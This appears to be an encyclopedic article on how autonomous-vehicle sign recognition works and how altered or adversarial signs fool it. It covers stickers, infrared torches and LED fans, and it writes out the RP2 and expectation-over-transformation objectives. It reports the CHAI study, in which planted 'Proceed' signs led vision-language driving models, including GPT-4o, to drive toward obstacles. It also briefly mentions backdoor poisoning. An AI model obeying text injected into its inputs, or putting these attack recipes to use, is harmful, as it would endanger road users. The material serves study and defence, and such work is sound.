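# Adversarial robustness of autonomous-vehicle perception to altered road signs

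## How a vehicle reads road signs

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a vehicle's software that finds and identifies road signs in camera images. It relies on neural networks, programs that learn to recognise things from labelled examples, and these can fail on a sign that any driver would read easily. Stickers, paint, projected light or a printed pattern may be enough to make the software miss a stop sign or mistake it for another sign. Adversarial robustness here means how reliably the software reads signs that someone has altered to mislead it. Researchers measure it mostly on stored images and simulated roads, which raises the question of whether such tests can count as evidence when an authority certifies that a real car is secure.

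Sign recognition has been on sale since 2008, when the Opel and Vauxhall Insignia gained a camera that recognised speed limit signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offered camera-based sign recognition. Since 2022, new vehicle types in the European Union have had to carry intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the limit or helps to keep to it. Its usefulness depends entirely on map data and camera recognition, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

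### One stop sign, from camera to brake

*Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) explains that a camera behind the windscreen, usually near the rear-view mirror, scans the road ahead. A sign's width in pixels is roughly the camera's focal length (also in pixels) times the sign's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide covers about 21 pixels at 70 metres and 150 pixels at 10 metres. A car that approaches the sign at a constant 50 km/h and takes 30 images a second collects about 150 images over those 70 metres. The sign is small and blurry in the early images, and by the time it is sharp, the car has little room to brake.

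Each image goes to a detector, a network that returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes that score below a chosen threshold and merges those that overlap. In some designs the detector also identifies the type of sign. In others it only locates the sign, and a second network, a classifier, identifies the type from the cropped box.

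The software then tracks the sign by linking its box in one image to its box in the next, so that a single bad frame does no harm. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary tracking usually keeps a sign in memory for under three seconds. Many commercial systems also use spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

A correctly identified sign may still not apply to the car. A common example is the speed limit on a motorway exit, which cameras on the main carriageway also detect. Mobileye (2023), a large supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, describes a further step that determines which lane a sign governs, and character recognition that reads supplementary text such as school hours or weight limits. Where signs are worn or missing, another network estimates the type of road from its general appearance, and from that a plausible speed limit.

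A vehicle can also check what its camera sees against a map. If the camera finds no stop sign where the map has one, the software has reason to be cautious. A map can also supply a speed limit when a tree blocks the view of Mobileye's cameras. Mobileye builds its map from signs and lanes recorded by cars' front cameras, which a cloud service merges and sends back to the vehicles. Mobileye (2026) reports that the map covers more than 95 percent of public roads in the United States and Europe, with data from over 8 million vehicles in the previous year. Because the map is mostly built from the same sort of camera reading, taken by other cars on other days, it helps more against a sticker added that morning than against one that has been there for a year.

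Tesla warns in the Model S manual that even its latest map data omits some stop signs, so its *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* feature "relies heavily" on the cameras. When the feature detects a stop sign, the car shows a message, slows down, displays a red line where it will stop, and stops there. The driver then presses the accelerator to continue. If no red line appears, the car does not slow for the intersection, and the driver is responsible for stopping.

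### Assistance and automation

Tesla's feature is driver assistance, so the software may brake, but a person must watch the road and is responsible for the result. Simpler systems only display the sign on the dashboard. Engineers use levels to describe how driving is divided between the car and the person. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed under constant human supervision. According to Electronic Design's *Vision-Language-Action Model Opens Level 4 Frontier for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a Level 3 driver must be available to take over when prompted, while a Level 4 vehicle needs no human intervention within its defined operating limits. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles.

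The consequences of a misreading depend on how much control the system has over the car. A wrong number on a display is an annoyance to a driver who has seen the real sign. Mobileye points out that false alerts can lead drivers to ignore the warnings or switch the system off, and that if the system controls the brakes, a false reading could slow the car abruptly and cause a rear-end collision. In a car with no driver, the only protection against a misreading is the car's other software and sensors.

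The boundary between driver assistance and automated driving has become harder for drivers to see. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of products, often called "L2++", that can do all of the driving to a chosen destination while a human supervises. These products legally count as assistance, but in practice the software acts on a sign first and the person has to notice if it acted wrongly, probably after many trips on which it did not.

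### Classifiers, detectors and their training images

Much of the research on altered signs concerns classifiers, and its results may not apply to a car. A classifier receives an image that a person or another program has already cropped around a sign. It chooses from a fixed list of sign types, so it usually fails by picking the wrong one. A detector has to search a whole street scene, in which the sign may fill a thousandth of the image. It can mislabel a sign, miss it, or report one that does not exist. Attacks that hide a sign or make a nonexistent one appear therefore target detectors. Fooling a classifier with a perfect crop does not show that the car would have produced that crop.

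Detectors come in two main designs. A one-stage detector, of which YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is the best-known family, processes the image once and predicts boxes and labels together for every part of it. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, then examines each region to label the object and refine the box. Wang and colleagues write that one-stage detectors are known for speed and two-stage detectors for accuracy. The difference matters to an attacker because a pattern can defeat a two-stage detector at either step, by preventing it from proposing the sign's region or by making it mislabel the sign.

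The signs a network can recognise depend on its training images. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the main public image collections in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, then merged many of them into their own, TS-1M. The figures below come from their paper.

| Dataset | Region | Sign types | Examples | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,855 | 2012 |
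| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,839 | 2013 |
| TT100K | China | 127 | 30,000 | 2016 |
| ARTS | United States | 175 | 36,187 | 2019 |
| MTSD | Worldwide | 313 | 206,388 | 2020 |
| TS-1M | Worldwide | 454 | 1,267,558 | 2026 |

GTSRB, the German benchmark, consists of cropped signs and suits classifiers. LISA and ARTS contain American road scenes with the signs marked, so they can also train detectors. COCO, also common in this research, is a large set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and the stop sign is the only road sign among them. A standard COCO detector can therefore detect stop signs without further training, but not speed limit signs, which is probably one reason so many attack studies begin with stop signs.

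A large dataset does not guarantee reliable sign recognition. Zhao and colleagues note that models trained on one region's signs often do markedly worse in another, even on signs that nominally mean the same thing, and that rare signs remain hard because there are few pictures of them. TS-1M's total also includes artificially varied copies of images. A high score on GTSRB shows only that a model can classify cropped images of 43 types of German sign, and robustness tests that start from such a model have the same limit.

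### Production systems in 2025 and 2026

The steps described above for a stop sign form a modular pipeline, with separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. Several makers have moved from this design to end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images and other inputs into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial shift to end-to-end systems to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said that training adjusts the whole system at once, from the controls back to the sensor inputs, according to Teslarati.

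A tester with access to a modular car's internal output, such as "stop sign, 0.93", can compare it with the actual sign. An end-to-end car may not have such an output, so the tester may have to judge from the driving whether the car read the sign correctly. This is difficult because a car that stops at an altered sign could have stopped because of the line on the road or the traffic ahead.

Makers also disagree about sensors. Weißenberg (2026) reports in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor, and that vehicles of both kinds still do not reliably recognise unusual situations. Extra sensors are of limited help with signs. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the geometry of a scene,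 while radar tracks speed. Lidar can confirm that a flat board stands at the roadside, but the cameras have to read what is printed on it.

Waymo checks permanent signs mainly against its detailed map. It treats the map as one more input, and using it frees computing power for new things such as a temporary stop sign. The map is therefore least useful for checking temporary signs. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the rest of the design. A fast network fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, trained on both pictures and text, runs alongside it and can interpret scenes that are rare in driving data, such as a vehicle on fire. Another network combines the two and proposes a path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so it uses its model to advise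 the faster components that control the vehicle.

Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker NVIDIA have developed a Level 2 system that, as NVIDIA describes it, combines an end-to-end network for the core driving with a parallel "classical" safety stack. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* page lists 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. A version from the Chinese firm Momenta is already on sale in China, and Mercedes-Benz plans to offer the feature in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. Before that, an early access programme begins in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

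Chinese developers differ over whether a driving model should use language. Just Auto reports that DeepRoute's system recognises signs, interprets text on the road and can explain its decisions step by step. XPeng's newest model, which Volkswagen has agreed to use, goes from vision to action without a language layer, according to CleanTechnica (2026). A model that can read words might resist a sticker that fools a shape recogniser, but it might also act on words that somebody has written for it to read.

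### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is often so small that a person would hardly notice it. A toy classifier shows how such a small change can alter the answer. Its input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. A total above zero means "stop" and a total below zero means "speed limit". The images that score exactly zero form the decision boundary between the two answers.

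Suppose a photograph of a stop sign scores +0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, a change of about two and a half steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 pixels lower it by 1, which takes the score across the boundary to −0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.01, which is why attacks are treated separately from dirt and fading. A sticker changes fewer pixels by a larger amount. Altering a tenth of the pixels by 0.1 each, in the right directions, also moves the total by 1.

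For small changes to an image, a real network behaves roughly like a simple sum, so an attacker who knows the network's parameters can calculate which way to change each pixel. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters. One common approach is to design the pattern on a surrogate model, a network the attacker does have, and hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack has transferred. Attacks can often transfer because networks that learn the same task from similar images tend to pick up similar cues, but transfer isn't guaranteed.

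For cars on the market, black-box transfer is the realistic case. Wang and colleagues chose it for their tests because commercial sign readers are closed products and nobody has an effective general method for reverse-engineering them. They also counted six earlier attacks that had used patches or posters to hide or fake signs in the physical world. Four had transferred from one academic model to another, and researchers had tried only two on a commercial car, each on a single vehicle model.

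## What counts as an altered sign

An altered sign is a sign, or an object that resembles one, whose appearance differs from the legally specified shape, colours, symbol and lettering because of wear, vandalism or an attack. Examples include a faded stop sign, a speed limit sign with a band's sticker on it and a stop sign printed with a computed pattern. Fog and tree shadows also change the camera's image, but they are driving conditions and would affect any sign in the same place.

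An adversarial sign is a sign that someone has altered to make a model err. The attacker usually finds the alteration by optimisation, in which a computer tries many candidate changes and keeps the most harmful ones.

### Wear, vandalism and adversarial design

An observer often cannot tell by looking whether a change is adversarial. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks that imitated the graffiti found on real signs, and others that used ordinary stickers and optimised only their position and angle. A vandal could put the same sticker in the same place, but the change would not be adversarial, because the vandal did not choose the spot for its effect on a model.

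As with the toy classifier above, realistic damage seems to do more harm when an attacker chooses it than when it is random. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, collected 2,272 images of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, and trained a generative network to turn one kind into the other. The network represents a style of damage as a list of numbers, and changing the numbers changes the cracks, rust, fading or dirt in the picture. Their attack, AdvWT, starts from a random style and tries 30 variations at a time. If none fools the classifier, it keeps the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer and searches more widely from there. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters.

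AdvWT's optimised damage fooled eight classifiers in an average of 91 percent of attempts with one collection of signs and 93 percent with another. A classifier with no special training misread 10 percent of signs with real damage, although that test used different images. AdvWT was less successful when its attacks were transferred to other classifiers, with average success rates of 45 to 64 percent on the first collection and 28 to 41 percent on the second.

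Irshad and colleagues describe this damage as emerging passively over time, but they generated it with a computer, and for the physical test they printed a 50 km/h sign and photographed it with a phone. Such a sign is adversarial, even though it looks worn. If rain and sun produced a pattern that a model misreads, the sign would count only as worn, however badly the model failed. Automotive Testing Technology International (2026) quotes Hong Joo Lee, one of the researchers, as saying that natural deterioration "can persist until a physical object is repaired or replaced". Both cases are equally dangerous to a passing car, but a tester has to estimate their risks differently, because a road survey can show how common a type of wear is but not how often somebody will attack.

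### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

Attacks fall into three kinds, one for each error a detector can make: hiding (it misses a real sign), appearing (it reports a sign that is not there) and misclassification (it mistakes one sign for another). A misclassification attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out but can do more harm. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a 50 km/h limit may drive on without stopping, whereas mistaking it for a "no vehicles" sign may only make the car behave oddly.

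The effect of an alteration depends on the model as well as the sign. In one infrared test, described below, the same pattern of light on a stop sign led one classifier to classify the sign as "no vehicles" and another to classify it as "keep right". A "hiding sticker" is therefore one that hides a sign from a particular detector, and it may have a different effect, or none, on another.

### Stickers, posters and visible light

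Stickers are the classic method. They are cheap and stay in place, but the most effective positions tend to cover the number or symbol, where a driver is looking. Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this by confining their printed patches to the sign's edge, and report success rates of up to 90 percent. A poster is a reprint of the whole sign face with the pattern included. It gives the attacker more area to work with and leaves no visible sticker edges, but it has to cover the entire sign.

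Light can change a sign's appearance without physically altering the sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several such methods. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Other researchers have cast shadows of a chosen shape onto signs. A projector can display a complete pattern on a sign, though anyone nearby can see it.

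Some methods exploit differences between a camera and an eye. GhostStripe uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker shows up as stripes across the sign. Another team made patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. The patches are inconspicuous by day but show up at night in an approaching car's headlights. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses fluorescent ink for a similar purpose.

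### Infrared light

The sensors in most digital cameras respond to near-infrared light, with wavelengths of about 780 to 1,000 nanometres, which people cannot see. A filter can block this light but makes the camera worse in the dark, and some carmakers leave it out. If the camera has no filter, an attacker can use infrared light to change how a sign looks to the car without changing how it looks to people. This is still an altered sign, provided that "appearance" includes what the camera records. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) demonstrated this with infrared lasers, arguing that people can see and respond to stickers, projections and odd shadows. Two papers from 2026 replaced the laser with cheaper parts.

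Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared torch at a sign through a transparent film printed with small black squares. The squares block some of the light, and the rest gives the sign a reddish tint in the camera's image. They placed the squares using a search that relied only on the classifier's output scores and took about four minutes per pattern. The equipment cost less than $50 and was small enough to hide behind a bush.

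For the main physical tests, they placed the torch two metres from the sign and used a small camera without an infrared filter. They made ten patterns for each type of attack. They then mounted the camera at the rear-view mirror and drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, per pattern for the stationary camera and per video frame for the moving car.

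| Intended effect | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | Moving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100 | 90 | 98.0 |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100 | 80 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100 | 100 | 84.5 |
| Sign read as any other sign | 100 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Sign missed altogether | 100 | 100 | 85.7 |

Bright light defeats most of these attacks. The stationary tests took place in light of about 1,000 lux, while daylight is often above 10,000. In simulation on German signs, the rate at which speed limits were misread as the lowest limit fell from 96 percent at 10 lux to under 5 percent at 5,000. Attacks that hid signs from the detector held up better. At 5,000 lux, they still worked on 85 percent of signs against a YOLO detector and 56 percent against Faster R-CNN.

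In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a small fan with infrared LEDs on its blades and mounted it in front of the sign. As the blades spin, the camera blends the moving lights into a disc or a pair of wedges. The fan looks almost transparent to people. The attacker can remotely switch the lights on for one chosen car and off for the next. Kühr and colleagues simulated the fan at many positions on the sign and mounted it where it caused the most misreadings.

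The tests covered 12 models, using a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign at distances of 5 to 20 metres, and measured how many frames each model misread in 30-second videos. With the 30 cm fan on the stop sign, the classifier ResNet-50 misread at least 99.7 percent of frames at every distance. A second classifier, ConvNeXt, misread 41 percent at 5 metres when the fan showed a disc, and all of them from 10 metres on. For the speed limit sign, the two classifiers misread 2 to 17 percent of frames at 5 metres, but 41 to 100 percent from 10 metres on. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 5 metres in 0.36 seconds, so a correct reading at that point comes very late. With the lights off and the fan still turning, both classifiers read every frame of both signs correctly.

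The exposure must last at least one turn of the fan, or the camera records only part of the pattern. Daylight exposures are too short, which limits the attack to dusk, night and other dim settings. The wedges sometimes failed even at night. ConvNeXt misread fewer than 1 percent of frames of the stop sign at 15 metres because the camera did not capture the shape properly. The errors were also untargeted, and "no vehicles" was the most common wrong answer.

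Both attacks require a camera without an infrared filter, and neither team tested its attack on a commercial car's sign reader. Zimmer and colleagues say that modern vehicles such as the Tesla Model 3 often lack the filter, and they reported their findings to Tesla, Mercedes and Mobileye. The experiments show that the method works on a suitable camera in poor light, but not how many cars it would affect.

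### Markings on the road

Lane lines, stop lines and painted arrows also have legal designs and tell drivers what to do, so changes to them belong with altered signs. An attacker can add false marks or disguise real ones. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that used a patch resembling ordinary road dirt to mislead the lane-centring feature of Level 2 cars. The software located the lane too far to the left, and the car steered left to follow it. Researchers usually study this kind of attack on simulated roads.

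The three effects do not fit lane marks very well. A lane detector estimates the position of a line, so its error is a distance, perhaps half a metre to the left, whose importance depends on the speed and the width of the lane. AdvRoad, another attack in the survey, is further from the subject because it involves no sign or marking. It works like an appearing attack, using posters that blend into the road surface and cause a detector to report an obstacle where there is none.

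### Attacks on the training data or the camera

Gupta and Passerone divide attacks on vehicle vision into those that act on the data, the model or the input. An altered sign acts on the input, because the attacker changes something at the roadside and leaves the camera and model as the maker built them. An attacker who poisons training data adds misleading examples to the images used to train a network. This requires access to the developer's data, perhaps years before the car reaches the sign, and developers protect against it by controlling that data. Anyone who tests a model by comparing a normal sign with an altered one also assumes that the model is sound. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a model can be poisoned so that it fails whenever a particular sticker appears. The sticker is then an alteration, but a test of ordinary stickers would probably not reveal the fault.

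Sensor tampering includes stickers on the lens, lasers aimed into it, and sound or radio interference with the camera's electronics. These attacks leave the sign unchanged and can also disrupt the camera's view of everything else. They usually have to reach one particular vehicle, whereas an altered sign can affect every susceptible car that passes. Infrared light shone on a sign counts as an alteration because the sign reflects it into the camera, but the same light shone straight into the lens would be sensor tampering.

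### Whether a person would still read the sign

Most studies require that a person could still read the altered sign correctly. Without this condition, an attack would prove little, because no person or model could read a stop sign painted entirely black. The condition also gives researchers a correct answer to score the model against.

In practice, researchers tend to measure whether people notice the change rather than whether they can still read the sign. A driver can notice a sticker and still read the sign correctly, or miss a changed digit and misread it. Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate how realistic their pictures looked on a scale of 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, AdvWT images 3.66, signs with laser beams 2.17, and signs with artificial shadows 1.66. The participants did not have to say what the signs meant, and a badly rusted sign can look realistic but be illegible.

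The most elaborate study of drivers, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Avara*, used a virtual-reality system. In the main experiment, 89 people wore an eye-tracking headset while a simulated self-driving car took them through three junctions. They passed a normal stop sign, then a dirty one, then an adversarial one made by one of five attack methods. The car stopped at the first two signs and ignored the adversarial one, and participants could take control at any time. Ma and colleagues recorded how long people looked at each sign, whether they took over, and how abnormal they later said the sign was.

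People rated the adversarial signs as more abnormal than the dirty sign, at 3.60 against 2.28 on a five-point scale, and looked at them for longer. The share who took control at the adversarial sign rose from 42 percent to 64 percent after a short lesson on such attacks. Participants looked for a long time at signs under a projected pattern and gave them high abnormality ratings, but only 52 percent took over, compared with 81 percent for signs with an artificial shadow, though one participant saw a shadow on a sign and thought it was normal.

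Avara gives only indirect evidence about whether people read the sign correctly. A person who takes over has probably recognised a stop sign, but a person who doesn't may have read it correctly and trusted the car. The comparison with the dirty sign is also weak, because the car braked for that sign but not for the adversarial one. The failure to brake gave people a reason to stare and to intervene whatever the sign looked like.

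Many researchers calculate how much the pixels have changed instead of running human trials. Ma and colleagues compared four such measures with their three measures of awareness. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.54, and several were close to zero. A small numerical change is therefore poor evidence that drivers will overlook the alteration, and no evidence that they will read the sign correctly. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the altered sign at the size a driver would see it, for as long as a driver would see it, and asking what it instructs them to do. The same test with an unaltered sign would give the baseline.

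A sign fails the condition outright if people misread it too, as they would if somebody used black tape to turn a 30 into a convincing 80. The sign is still altered, and a car that obeys it is still speeding, but the model has made the same mistake as a person. Counting it as an adversarial sign would confuse forgery with a weakness of neural networks. The car might still catch the forgery by checking its map. For signs that only some people read correctly, say seven in ten, the fairest course is to report the share.

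### Pictures of signs and written commands

A billboard advertisement may contain an accurate picture of a stop sign. People recognise the sign but drive on, because a picture in an advertisement plainly does not apply to them. Under a broad reading, the billboard counts as an altered sign because it is a sign-like object outside the legal design, but it is not adversarial because nobody designed it to fool a car. The detector is in a sense right to report a stop sign, and the error comes later, if the car treats the picture as an instruction. Gupta and Passerone describe a deliberate version in which attackers show false speed limits or pedestrians on electronic displays to make cars speed or brake. That is an appearing attack, although the image may be identical to one in an innocent advertisement.

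Written commands raise the same problem for vehicles that use vision-language models. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed readable text in the scene to change such a model's decisions. A language model proposes short commands, and their method then searches for the most effective combination of words and colours. They tested it on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about the car's camera images before choosing an action. In one scene, where people were crossing in front of a stationary car, a sign reading "Proceed" made the system drive on in one set of colours but had no effect in another.

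On images that Burbano and colleagues had not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when there was no sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose it 51 percent of the time with a sign and 33 percent without. Both models date from 2024. The researchers also printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. With a sign on the blocking robot, GPT-4o gave the order to go 88 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. In one case its output mentioned a possible collision, but it still gave the order to go because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD".

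The model read these signs correctly, as a person would. The readability condition therefore needs to cover what a person would do as well as what a person would read. Few drivers would run into an obstacle to follow instructions on a piece of paper, so the signs are adversarial. They are closest to an appearing attack, since the system accepts an instruction that has no authority. Bystanders may not understand the signs, since commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish ("Turn izquierda") also worked on DriveLM.

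Ignoring all such text would not solve the problem, because road workers hold up boards with instructions that drivers are expected to follow. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car unable to read text would miss these instructions. The same message can be a valid instruction or an attack, depending on who is holding the board.

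## How adversarial signs are designed

To design an adversarial sign, an attacker expresses an aim, such as making a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, as a number called the loss. The loss is high when the model classifies the sign correctly and falls as the output approaches the one the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, a computer lowers the loss through many rounds of small changes to the pixels. Developers train networks in much the same way, except that training changes the model's parameters instead of the image.

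Minimising the loss alone would not produce a usable sign. The solution might alter the sky behind the sign, repaint the whole sign, or use colours that no printer can reproduce. The optimisation problem therefore needs further terms to rule out such solutions.

### The RP2 objective

Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) is an early formulation that researchers still use to test new models. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, define it as a search for the change δ that minimises this sum:

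λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y∗ ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The change in colour at each pixel, which the computer has to find |
| M | The mask, a grid with ones where the pattern may go and zeros elsewhere |
| ‖M·δ‖ₚ | The size of the masked change: the sum of the pixel changes if p = 1, or the square root of the sum of their squares if p = 2 |
| λ | A weight that sets how much the size counts |
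| NPS | The non-printability score, which is high if the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce |
| xᵢ | One picture of the sign, from a collection that shows it in different conditions |
| Tᵢ | A step that fits the pattern to picture xᵢ, for example by rotating it if the sign is rotated |
| f | The classifier, whose parameters stay fixed |
| y∗ | The wrong answer that the attacker wants |
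| J | The loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from y∗ |
| E | The average over the pictures xᵢ |

The mask keeps the pattern on the sign. Eykholt and colleagues also shaped the mask like graffiti, which most people expect on a street and ignore. Increasing λ, the weight on the size penalty, makes the pattern fainter but less likely to cause a misclassification. To calculate the non-printability score, the computer takes each colour in the pattern, multiplies together its distances from all the colours a printer can produce, and adds up the products. A printable colour adds zero to the score.

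The team's main result, presented at a computer vision conference in 2018, used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier, trained on 17 common American signs, misclassified the sign as a 45 mph limit sign from all 15 stationary camera positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away. It made the same mistake in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers had built the classifier, knew its parameters and cropped every image around the sign by hand. With random crops, the share of images misread as the 45 mph limit fell to 70 percent on average.

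RP2 still has some effect on newer networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign. Four classifiers, each shown the sign from four distances of up to 4.6 metres, misclassified it in 10 of 16 cases, although the researchers had designed the bars on other models. Other recent attacks are also less effective on classifiers they were not designed on. When Ji and colleagues photographed small A4 prints of their edge patches, the patches fooled the classifier used to design them in close to 80 percent of cases, but fooled other classifiers less often.

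### Why one view is not enough

RP2's last term includes an average because a moving camera never records the same image twice. A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose a strip of a stop sign consists of four cells, and the attacker can brighten or darken each by up to 0.1. Close up, the camera records each cell as one pixel, and the classifier gives the four pixels weights of +3, −1, +3 and −1. From farther away, the camera records only two pixels, each the average brightness of two adjacent cells, and each has a weight of +3. The unaltered sign scores +0.3 in both views, and any score above zero means "stop".

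To lower the close-up score as much as possible, the attacker darkens the cells with positive weights and brightens the others. This lowers the score by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 0.8. From farther away, each pixel averages one darkened and one brightened cell, so the changes cancel out and the classifier still outputs "stop". Darkening all four cells lowers the close-up score by only 0.1 × (3 − 1 + 3 − 1) = 0.4, but the distant score by 0.1 × (3 + 3) = 0.6.

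| Pattern | Score close up | Score farther away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Tuned to the close view | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Tuned to the average | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

A computer that minimises the average score across the two distances selects the plain dark strip, which works at both. The pattern tuned to the close view also has a negative average but fails at one distance, so a good average does not guarantee that a pattern works at both.

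Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured this kind of failure on printed stop signs with patterns designed without averaging. At half a metre, a YOLO detector found signs with one type of pattern 45 percent as often as unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres it found them 96 percent as often, probably because the fine detail had blurred away. But one of their coarser patterns, designed for a classifier, was more effective against the detector at 1.5 metres than at half a metre.

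The general remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker chooses a range of transformations t, such as changes of distance, angle and lighting, and searches for the altered image x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y∗ | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the answer y∗ that the attacker wants, x is the original image, d is the visible difference between two images, λ is again a weight, and E is the average over the transformations. The computer can't try every possible view, so it draws a new random batch of transformations at each step.

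Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 digital images. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.4 percent of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier identified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image, so a pattern that must work from many positions is harder to conceal.

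Designers of sign attacks have adapted the idea in several ways. Eykholt and colleagues averaged over real photographs as well as computed variations, because they suspected that computed ones miss some physical effects. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes a sign that nests two patterns, one for short range and one for long range. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues added blur and reduced resolution to imitate a camera in a moving car.

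### Hiding and appearing attacks

RP2 was designed for classifiers, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that RP2's stop signs did not fool the detectors YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Detectors are harder to fool partly because they score many candidate boxes in each image. YOLO v2 scores 1,805, and it detects the sign if even one of those boxes scores high enough.

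Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore gave RP2 a new loss for hiding attacks. The loss is the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and RP2 lowers this probability until it falls below the detection threshold. They also replaced the size penalty with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from farther away. They designed the patterns on YOLO v2, then tested transfer by running the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The recordings began about nine metres from the sign. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

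| Pattern and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Stickers, Faster R-CNN | 58.9 | 18.9 |

An appearing attack has to raise two scores, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object and its score for the attacker's chosen label. The version Eykholt and colleagues tried raises the box's confidence first, then the label's score. In early tests, YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video.

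Jia and colleagues used different loss formulas for hiding and appearing attacks. If P is the confidence that a box contains an object and V is the probability of the attacker's label, the hiding loss is based on 1/(1 − P), which falls as P falls. The appearing loss is based on 1/(P × V), which stays high unless P and V are both high. It is about 11 when P is 0.9 and V is 0.1, and about 1.2 when both are 0.9. The appearing loss has no size penalty because the pattern starts from a blank image and has no original sign to resemble. The misclassification loss keeps P high while lowering the probability of the correct label.

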